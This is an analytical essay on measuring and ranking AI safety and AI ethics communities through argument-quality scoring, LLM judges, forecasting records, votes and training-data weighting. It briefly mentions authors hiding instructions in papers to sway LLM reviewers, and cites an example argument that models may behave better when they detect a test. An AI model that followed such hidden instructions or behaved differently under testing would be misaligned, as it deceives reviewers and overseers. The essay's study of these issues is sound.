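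Conference review has well-documented faults. Computer scientists have to review dense papers without pay, and some now hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from a language model. A 2013 review of research on peer review, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found biases related to gender, language, nationality and prestige, and a tendency to resist unfamiliar ideas. Peer review can also miss fraud, as it did with Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which stood for 12 years before it was debunked.

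But a forum post is criticized only by the people who choose to read it. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. People who choose their venue for these reasons will get fast criticism, but mostly from colleagues who share their assumptions. Conferences require at least some strangers to read the work, even if they read it badly.

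Research inside AI companies may get neither kind of scrutiny before release. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. Outsiders can't correct for a standard that varies with the conclusion, because they see only the papers that passed.

Researchers could compare the two systems directly by writing realistic papers, planting known errors in each, and sending half to conference reviewers and half to a forum, with the organisers' knowledge. They could count how many errors each group found and how long it took. Some errors should be calculation mistakes, which any careful reader could catch. Others should be mistaken assumptions that are popular on the forum or among conference reviewers, since each group is most likely to miss the ones its own members hold.

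## Can the quality of argument be scored from text?

Planted errors would test how carefully a community's readers check a paper. A more direct proposal is to have trained coders or a language model score the arguments in a sample of the community's own posts, papers and essays. This would not require waiting until 2030 for results, and it would work for ethics scholars as well as forecasters. It would also cover disputes that no outcome can settle, such as how much people alive today owe to future generations.

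Scoring the quality of argument from text works only if people can agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, think they often can. Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most good overall. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is true, but if someone defends it only for a finite world, most people can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant.

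### What coders record

Here is a short argument about AI: "Some models behave better when they detect a test. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and cause harm after release. Companies should not rely on such tests alone."

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 to grade parliamentary speeches. A coder looks for demands, which are statements about what someone should do, and notes whether the speaker gave no reason, an incomplete reason, one complete reason or several. The coder also records whether anyone interrupted the speaker, and whether the speaker appealed to the common good, respected other groups and opposing arguments, and offered a compromise. The argument about testing makes one demand and gives one complete reason for it, but it would score badly on respect for opposing arguments because it mentions none.

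Coders with different views about AI could use the index because they don't have to decide whether a reason is true. But a speaker could outscore someone who gives a true reason by being more polite and giving more reasons, even if those reasons are false.

The 2017 taxonomy by Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues, which has three main parts, examines the argument itself in more depth. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most commonly adopted taxonomy.

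| Quality | What the coder judges | The argument about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion | Depends on whether models really do behave better during tests |
| Rhetorical | Whether the style, tone, order, emotional appeal and author's credibility would persuade the audience | Clear and calm, but gives no reason to trust the author |
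| Dialectical | Whether the argument helps to resolve the wider dispute and answers objections | Ignores the reply that testers could disguise their tests |

Judging whether a premise is believable requires an opinion about AI. A rater who thinks models can't recognise tests would give the example a low mark for logic, even if the conclusion follows from the premises. The logic score therefore depends partly on the rater's position in the dispute it is supposed to help settle.

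Argument quality also varies with the type of text. *What Pulls the Strings?* (Sanei, Amiri et al., 2025) adapted the taxonomy to grade 304 discussions about the usability of five software projects. The opening posts contained better arguments than the comments. If a study compared one community's essays with another's replies, some of the difference would come from the format.

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds, so researchers don't need outside coders to identify the successful replies. They look for features that those replies share. According to *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025), research on persuasion has mostly examined features such as word choice and how people take turns.

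*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a language model to find features of texts. The language model compares texts in pairs and describes how they differ, and a statistical model combines the comparisons into a score for each feature. On ChangeMyView, the method predicted persuasion about as well as established methods. However, the forum's marks show only that someone changed their mind, and a misleading statistic can persuade people as well as a sound one.

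### When raters disagree

A score means little if another rater would have given a very different one. The usual check for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts their agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 posts supports its main claim.

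| | Second rater: supported | Second rater: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: supported | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First rater: unsupported | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100 posts, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45, or 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49, which is much weaker agreement than 75% suggests.

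Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad texts. If two raters each approve 90 of 100 posts and agree on 84, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. Kappa can therefore be low even for competent raters when nearly all of a forum's posts are good, or nearly all are bad.

Even AI safety researchers agree little about which research proposals in their field are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten researchers score 135 proposals for safety research, with four scoring each proposal. When they worked alone, two researchers preferred the same one of two proposals only 53% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so this is a kappa of about 0.06. Agreement rose to 68%, a kappa of 0.36, when pairs of researchers first discussed their scores and Baig and colleagues counted only the judgements in which a researcher was strongly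 confident.

They also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix these problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Two careful people can disagree for these reasons, and safety researchers and ethics scholars probably differ more on these points than ten safety researchers do among themselves.

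Romberg and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore keep individual ratings and study the pattern of disagreement. If half the raters give an essay 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, its average is the same as that of an essay everyone rates 3, so the average doesn't show whether raters disagreed. Of the 103 argument-quality datasets they reviewed, only 24 kept individual ratings. Just five had raters selected to balance characteristics such as gender or political views, and many included no information about the raters.

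Some disagreements between raters disappear when each rater's scores are combined. Four experts in Cooper and colleagues' project rated an objection to approval voting, which lets people vote for several candidates. Their marks for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 out of 1, but their overall marks were all between 0.27 and 0.35. The expert who thought the objection strongest also rated the point it attacked as less central than two of the others did. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise multiplying strength by centrality before comparing raters.

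### Language models as coders

Human coding is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In the research that Korre and colleagues reviewed, models matched people at identifying the structure of an argument and judging its coherence, and they labelled politeness and disagreement reliably. They were worse at recognising irony and humour, and at judging whole discussions. The last weakness is serious for comparing communities, because coders often have to read a whole thread to see whether members answer objections.

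LMCA, a dataset by Cooper and colleagues, tests harder judgements. It contains texts that defend positions on subjects including AI safety and ethics, along with objections to those texts. Experts rate the objections on seven scales, such as clarity and correctness.

One text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry her. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because a report of someone's moral belief is still a factual claim. Three experts gave the objection overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another objection began with the same sentence but placed the hidden "ought" in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the experts gave it marks between 0.95 and 1.

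Models have improved since then. LMCA now has 1,461 objections. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the best models were still well below that ceiling, but estimated that models would start to approach it in about a year.

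Models did much worse on TASTE. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident in a preference after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. This is barely better than chance, since a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs. The other leading models they tested scored as low as about 41%, and none did significantly better than guessing.

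Fable 5's low score may partly reflect bias as well as a lack of skill. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions. To average 60% overall, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals came from the same question, while guessing would have averaged half. The models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

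A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. The objection is reasonable, but a project grading thousands of forum posts could hardly spend more time on each.

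The two benchmarks also test different skills. A judge on LMCA can compare an objection with the text it is about, while a judge on TASTE has to guess which research will prove useful. Language models therefore seem better suited to checking whether a post answers a particular objection than to deciding whether a community works on the right problems.

### What a judge may reward by mistake

A biased rater can still rank texts usefully if the bias affects all of them equally, but it may not when communities write in different styles. LessWrong authors often begin by stating how confident they are, while ethics papers are more likely to begin with a case of harm and a theory that explains it. Raters may prefer the style they already know.

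In LMCA, the organisers hid the source of each objection from the raters, but the organisers' own long objections had a distinctive style and were almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising that style. People also copy one another's language, and Korre and colleagues cite evidence that low-status people imitate the style of high-status people more than the reverse. A community's shared style may thus reflect whom its members admire, but not how well they reason.

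Length is another problem. Arnaudo and colleagues note that language models tend to favour longer texts and can favour a text because of its position in the prompt. On TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Researchers can average over both orders, but correcting for length is harder because a longer essay may contain more evidence.

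Judges may also mistake stated uncertainty for care. An author who writes "I'm about 70% confident" sounds more thoughtful than one who just makes the claim, but anyone can add such a phrase without thinking harder. Only a record of outcomes can show whether the author's 70% claims come true about 70% of the time. A simple test of the judge would be to add or remove these phrases without changing the argument and see whether the score changes. Arnaudo and colleagues' method could also help, since it can show which features make a language model more likely to rate one text above another.

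A model's score can depend as much on the wording of its instructions as on the text. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals. In its tests, Llama 3.3, an older open model, identified 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. With harsher instructions it identified 55.6%, but it also rejected 25.6% of the sound ones.

Suppose 20% of one community's proposals are unsound and 40% of another's. This judge would reject about 1% of the first community's proposals and 2% of the second's with the standard instructions, and about 32% and 38% with the harsher ones. The measured gap would therefore be about one or six percentage points, depending on the instructions, when the true gap is 20.

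The most serious problem arises when a judge has learned what good reasoning looks like from one side of the debate. All ten raters in TASTE were AI safety researchers, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from human ones presented in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In LMCA, a single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. These choices make sense for organisations that want models to help with safety research. But a model with a perfect score might only have learned what these researchers like, and using it to compare the safety and ethics communities would mean judging both by the safety community's standards.

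### Votes on forums

Forum members score millions of posts and comments by voting on them. Researchers sometimes use this kind of data as a measure of quality. Of the datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, 18 had labels drawn automatically from existing sources. Votes are easy to collect, and they come from people who know the subject and chose to read the text.

Upvotes also reward agreement. Suppose 100 people read two equally good posts with opposite conclusions, and 80 agree with the first while 20 agree with the second. If readers upvote a good post 60% of the time when they agree with it and 30% when they don't, the first post gets 54 votes and the second gets 36. LessWrong also gives more weight to votes from members whose posts have been popular, so the preferences of established members count for more.

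LessWrong partly separates judgments of quality from agreement by letting readers vote on each for every comment. The most informative votes are probably upvotes for quality from people who disagree with the comment, and a community could publish the share of its popular comments that receive them. But votes can't be used to rank communities, because each forum has different readers and conference papers in AI ethics have no comparable votes.

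### A fairer comparison

A better test would start with questions that several communities have written about, such as whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, or whether governments should license the largest training runs. The organisers would define a pool of texts from each community, covering the same years and formats, and draw from it at random. If each community nominated its best work instead, one with a few excellent writers and many poor ones could score well.

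Next, someone would rewrite every argument in the same plain style and at a similar length, removing names and jargon. A language model could do this cheaply, but it might also repair a gap in the logic or drop an important qualification, so the original authors should check the new versions. The organisers could also include arguments with known flaws and check that the flaws remained after rewriting. Raters would then guess which community each argument came from. If they guessed much better than chance, the rewriting would not have hidden the arguments' origins well enough.

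Raters from every community would score all the arguments, and the organisers would report each group's ratings separately. The table shows an invented result on a five-point scale.

| | Rated by safety researchers | Rated by ethics scholars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety arguments | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Ethics arguments | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

The safety community would score 0.7 points higher than the ethics community if only safety researchers rated the arguments, and 0.7 points lower if only ethics scholars did. Together, the ratings show no difference in quality, but raters strongly prefer arguments from their own side. Machine-learning academics could serve as a third group of raters, though they also have a stake in how people see AI.

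The test would have to be larger than TASTE. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Reducing that to five points would require about 384 independent pairs. At ten minutes per text, a rater would need 128 hours to read every pair, so the organisers would probably have to divide the pairs among raters.

It isn't clear that anyone has run a test like this on AI-risk discussion. LMCA hid the sources of its arguments but did not compare communities, while TASTE used raters from only one community and proposals written by a model.

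The final step would be to check the ratings against later events. Before the rating began, the organisers would list every claim in the arguments that they could check within two years. If the highly rated arguments contained more true claims, that would be evidence that the scores measure more than taste. Baig and colleagues note that some researchers already test judgements of research ideas in a similar way, by comparing them with the results of later experiments.

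This check would also need a large sample. Suppose 65% of the claims in the better-rated half of the arguments prove true, compared with 50% in the other half. With 100 claims in each half, that gap would be only about twice its standard error. Many arguments about extinction would also contain no claim that anyone could check within two years.

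## The case against ranking communities

Forecast scores, correction rates, citation ratios and argument ratings can all be used to rank communities. Opponents think a ranking would mislead people even if every measurement behind it were accurate. Some doubt that a community is the right thing to score. Others worry about what people would do to raise their scores, and about who would do the scoring.

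### Who belongs to which community

Anyone ranking communities first has to decide which community each author's work belongs to. In the co-authorship network that Roytburg and Miller studied, 1,233 authors had published only safety work, 1,003 only ethics work, and 2,328 both.

Suppose that on some measure out of 100, the safety-only and ethics-only authors both average 60 and the mixed authors average 70. If the scorer counts the mixed authors as safety researchers, safety averages 66.5 and ethics 60. If the scorer counts them as ethics scholars, ethics averages 67 and safety 60. Leaving them out produces a tie but discards half of the authors, including many of the best.

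The label "AI safety" is also vague. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a great deal of safety work on practical problems with current systems, such as making models harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. People can do this work without having any view about extinction, and the safety community's score could depend on whether the scorer included them.

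Bristow and colleagues call the division between safety and ethics a false binary and point out that people's views on AI don't fall into two sets. People who agree on whether AI will soon do most paid work may disagree on whether companies should release models openly. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Security professionals, open-source developers and regulators fit neither camp.

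They also worry that sorting people into camps makes conflict worse. Sorting leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side and so help each camp understand the other. A ranking could discourage them further by giving members a reason to defend their community's score.

Bristow and colleagues accept that the two camps differ in some real ways. The camps tend to disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, they come from different academic traditions, and co-authorship patterns show a real separation between them. But so many people fall between the camps that an average score for either depends heavily on where the scorer draws the line.

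Even when it is clear who belongs to a community, its average score is a poor guide to any one member's accuracy. Suppose one community's members have an average Brier score of 0.18 and another's 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the less accurate community will be more accurate than one from the other about 39% of the time.

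The obvious alternative is to score individuals. Someone with no track record is best judged by their community's average, but their own record should soon matter more. If luck on each question adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the weight on a member's own record after n independent questions should be

n / (n + 0.15²/0.05²) = n / (n + 9)

After nine questions, a person's forecasting record deserves as much weight as the community average, and after 81 it deserves 90% of the weight. Reaching those weights would take more AI questions, because they are so closely related, but a community's score would still matter much less for people who forecast regularly.

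Scoring institutions is another option. Unlike a loose community, a company or research institute has a staff list, publishes under its own name, can promise to correct its errors, and has people with the authority to answer for it.

### Judging the argument instead of the arguer

Whether a claim is true does not depend on who makes it. The pseudonymous blogger titotal correctly showed that one version of the *AI 2027* simulation always reached infinite task lengths after 50 months. A reader who had dismissed titotal because titotal's community scored low would have missed this error.

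The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about probability forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They think people should ask for evidence behind forecasts of AI catastrophe, just as readers would if the two writers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They say that nobody owes the AI safety community deference about AI safety.

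This advice works for people who can assess the evidence, but most people can't, and they still have to vote, choose careers or write laws. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics Part 1 Introduction* suggests that outsiders might reasonably defer more to traditional scholarship than to effective altruist writing, because many of the movement's texts come from authors without advanced degrees in their subjects or much of a publication record. This is also a judgement about the arguers, and it relies on credentials, which a novice can check more easily than an argument.

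Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that anyone who puts any stock in estimates of extinction risk should prefer those of superforecasters to those of AI experts, because past research found that domain experts forecast worse. But in the XPT, the AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the questions about AI tests, so a group's general reputation can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular subject.

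A community's score is most useful to readers who can't check any of an argument themselves. A reader who has worked through a proof and found it sound learns nothing more from the author's affiliation, but one who can check only two of an argument's five steps may still find the affiliation somewhat useful.

### Questions that no forecast can settle

Communities also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues associate the safety camp with utilitarianism and the ethics camp with prioritizing the people who are worst off.

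Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first would prevent 1,000 serious injuries across the whole population, and the second would prevent 800 among its poorest members. Someone who thinks that preventing an injury to a poor person matters 1.5 times as much will value the second programme at 1,200 and prefer it. Forecasters can be right or wrong about how many injuries each programme would prevent, but no outcome could show that 1.5 was the wrong weight.

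Historical claims cause a different problem. Some ethics scholars trace the safety community's concerns to eugenics. Historians can test that claim with letters and publications, but it makes no prediction that a forecaster could score. Even if true, it would not show that today's arguments about AI are wrong. According to Bristow and colleagues, these scholars accept that nobody knows how many AI developers hold the ideas the scholars object to.

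Many moral disputes have a factual part. Ethics scholars often complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms. Researchers can check this by looking at funding and press coverage, and Bristow and colleagues recommend testing such claims wherever possible. A scorer could then grade the factual claims and not the values, but this would leave out much of the ethics community's work, so a low score, or none, would reveal little about that work.

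### Are probabilities of catastrophe too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, because nobody has a sound method for estimating it. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but no similar extinctions have happened. Scientists can estimate the risk of a gigantic asteroid impact because they know how often smaller ones occur and understand the physics. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on future technology and on how governments respond.

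That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters especially when governments consider restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of models. They say such restrictions in a liberal democracy should not depend on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

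They also argue that track records can't show whose estimate to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always states it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. G could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that F would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G.

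The number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions in this example, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. On those events, F's average advantage would be 0.01²/3, and the variance of the difference between their scores would be about 0.01³/3. The number of such questions needed would be

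1.645² × (0.01³/3) / (0.01²/3)² ≈ 810

Scorers could therefore detect exaggerated estimates of rare events if they had enough of these events to ask about. But nobody has 810 past events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the objection about the lack of similar cases still applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it means their essay covers only one direction in which the estimates could be wrong.

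One critic, Aryeh Englander, commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that uncertainty about the risk is a problem for their position too. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies should not also help if it is high.

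The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses critics of P(doom)-based policy of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This seems unfair, since the critics largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to using these particular probabilities in policy.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer ones. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which has an interest in promoting numerical forecasts, but gives a good example of what numbers can add. In the winter of 2021–22, news outlets disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The Metaculus crowd put the probability at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, wars are common enough for forecasters to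 learn from earlier ones.

Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, including one of Hickman's own. Hickman imagines a person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a huge cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total. Nobody could have spotted this if the person had only called the risk "very unlikely".

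Analysts could also ask for more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three unseen sides. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. The "belief" that the die will roll a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because only two sides definitely don't. A probability estimate based on the visible sides would be 1/3.

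By this method, two experts could both say 25% and mean very different things. One might see strong evidence on both sides, with belief and plausibility both at 0.25. The other might know almost nothing, with a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997. Someone who ranked them by a single probability would treat them as identical.

Communities could still be scored on their predictions of nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at predicting them, but they doubt that most benchmarks show much about AI's effects on the world.

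### Adding the scores together

A ranking based on several measures needs a weight for each. Suppose community A scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.4 on openness, while community B scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on openness | A's total | B's total | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |

Community A ranks first whenever accuracy has a weight above 0.625. No fact about either community makes 0.7 a better weight than 0.5, so the person who chooses the weights can decide which community ranks first.

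The choice of scale can also change the ranking. Many rankings rescale each measure so that the best performer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A would then score 1 for accuracy and 0 for openness, and B the reverse. With the same weight of 0.6 on accuracy as before, A would now win by 0.6 to 0.4 instead of losing.

Scorers can avoid choosing weights by publishing the separate scores and letting readers weight them. Someone who needs a forecast of next year's benchmark results may care only about accuracy. If scorers insist on a total, they should report the range of weights for which each community comes first. A community comes first under all weights only if it scores best on every measure.

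### What people do to raise their scores

Once a score brings money or influence, people have a reason to raise the score without improving what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

Forecasters can improve their average Brier score, where lower is better, by choosing easy questions. The expected score of someone who correctly gives an event a probability of q is q(1 − q). Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80% to protect that average, even if they know the exact probability. An honest forecast of 50%, for example, would score 0.25 and make their average worse. These are often the questions on which decision-makers most need help.

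Requiring everyone to answer the same questions prevents this, but the details of the scoring rule can create new loopholes. At the time, Good Judgment Open averaged people's scores over the period a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. The first two weeks count for the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasters who believe the chance is 10% would get the best expected score by saying 74% for those two weeks. The platform could have fixed this by giving those weeks the same weight in both cases.

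Competition can also make people secretive. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster admitted commenting less after realising it was better not to share. A ranking that rewarded communities for beating their rivals could make them less open too.

Selective reporting is another danger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. A community could similarly enter ten forecasting teams under different names and later claim only the winner. If all ten had equal skill, the best would score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average by luck alone. To prevent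 this, organisers could make every community register its teams in advance and publish all their results.

Citation measures have caused trouble in universities. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019) compared G10 countries between 2000 and 2016 and found that the share of Italy's citations that came from within Italy rose after the country changed its rules for evaluating researchers. The study attributes this to researchers citing themselves and forming groups that cite one another.

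*The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (2021) criticises the Italian study for not ruling out other explanations. A country's share of self-citations can rise even when it cites itself less. If it cites itself 30 times out of 100 one year and 27 times out of 60 the next, the share goes from 30% to 45%. The Italian case therefore suggests, but does not prove, that researchers were gaming the rules.

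A measure that rewarded openness would tempt authors to pad their papers with outside citations. An author with ten outside citations out of 40 could raise the outside share from 25% to 40% by citing ten more outside papers they had barely read. Auditors could counter this by checking whether the text discusses the cited papers' arguments, but that takes much longer than counting citations.

People can fake changes of mind. A community leader who privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% could announce 30%, attend a debate and then claim to have moved to 20%. Organisers could collect sealed estimates before announcing the debate, but a leader who plans ahead could exaggerate in those as well. Correction rates are just as easy to inflate unless auditors ignore trivial errors. A community that has fixed 12 of its 30 errors could plant 20 spelling mistakes, correct them all and raise its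 rate from 40% to 64%.

Random audits help with most of these tricks, because people can't polish every paper and post as carefully as the few they expect someone to check. Keeping the stakes low also helps, because people have much less reason to cheat on a score that researchers use to study communities than on one that decides who gets funding.

### Who does the measuring

The Forecasting Research Institute, which produces much of the evidence on AI forecasting, gets much of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) describes two grants totaling $10.08 million over three years. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a further $1.071 million grant for a panel of AI experts, classed under the funder's work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's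 *Forecasting* puts the funder's total spending on forecasting at more than $44 million over 31 grants, and names Metaculus among the recipients.

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, estimates that effective altruists have put a total of nearly $100 million into forecasting. The figure is rough. The author wrote that the Swift Centre had received millions, then promised a correction after the centre replied that it had not.

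The institute's chief executive disclosed in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* that the institute has also done commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grants. The chief executive thinks it is especially important to compare the safety community's forecasts with those of more typical experts when deciding how far to trust each. The institute would therefore help to judge between two groups while depending on a funder of one of them.

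The institute's results so far don't look like attempts to please that funder. The superforecasters in the XPT gave extinction estimates far below those of many people in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy later awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for the write-up. One reader of the chief executive's comment called the superforecasters' estimates "ludicrous" and thought nobody should base decisions on them.

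Bias could still enter through less visible choices, such as which questions to ask and whom to invite. The chief executive says that surprisingly few of the institute's experts expect AI to transform the world as soon or as completely as AI company leaders and safety researchers do. The institute plans to collect more forecasts from people who expect such a rapid and complete change. This would allow a fairer comparison between the two views, but a sceptic might suspect the institute of adding people who agree with its funder. The institute could make that suspicion easier to test by publishing its selection rules before recruiting.

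Finding a neutral replacement would be hard. Ethics scholars compete with safety researchers for attention, companies that sell forecasts benefit when people value forecasting, and AI companies build the language models that might grade arguments. It might be better for several communities to design the measures together, with money from funders who disagree about AI. They could also publish the individual forecasts and ratings so a team with different backers could recalculate the scores using its own boundaries and weights.

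## Weighting communities in training data

An AI company could use a community's score when deciding how much of that community's writing to train its models on. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers already give some of these documents more weight than others, usually for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

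### How developers weight text

Filtering removes documents altogether. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a public training dataset, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The makers of another dataset, FineWeb-Edu, had a language model score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those scores using less compute. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3.

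Mixture weights set how much of the training text comes from each source. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small open model whose developers weighted each source in proportion to its size, so training sampled all the sources at the same rate. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its model on a more varied mixture for about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or three-quarters of pretraining, and then switched to a higher-quality one.

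Developers can also give a document more weight by having a model read it several times. *K2-V2* (2025) set these weights by counting how many copies of a document existed on the web. A document with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 copies got a weight of 10. The paper acknowledges that duplication is only an indirect sign of quality. An essay about AI might be widely copied because it is famous rather than because it is excellent.

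Provenance labels are text added to training documents to identify their source, such as a web address at the top. They don't change how much of each source the model is trained on.

### A small forum repeated ten times

LessWrong shows how much repetition can matter. A copy of the forum from May 2026, *lesswrong 260509*, contains 45,933 posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,338 comments averaging 106 words. That is about 157 million words, or roughly 210 million tokens. Suppose a developer adds the forum to a corpus, bringing the total to 450 billion tokens, about the size of the one used for OPEN-1B. Suppose also that the whole corpus contains a billion tokens about AI risk, 100 million of them from the forum.

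| | Forum read once | Forum read ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's share of all tokens | 0.05% | 0.46% |
| Forum's share of tokens about AI risk | 10% | 53% |

If a source's share is s and the developer repeats it k times, its new share is

ks / (1 − s + ks)

For AI risk this gives (10 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 1), or 53%, so most of the training text about AI risk would come from one website. The forum would still be less than half a percent of the whole corpus, and the extra copies would hardly affect what the model learned about chemistry or French.

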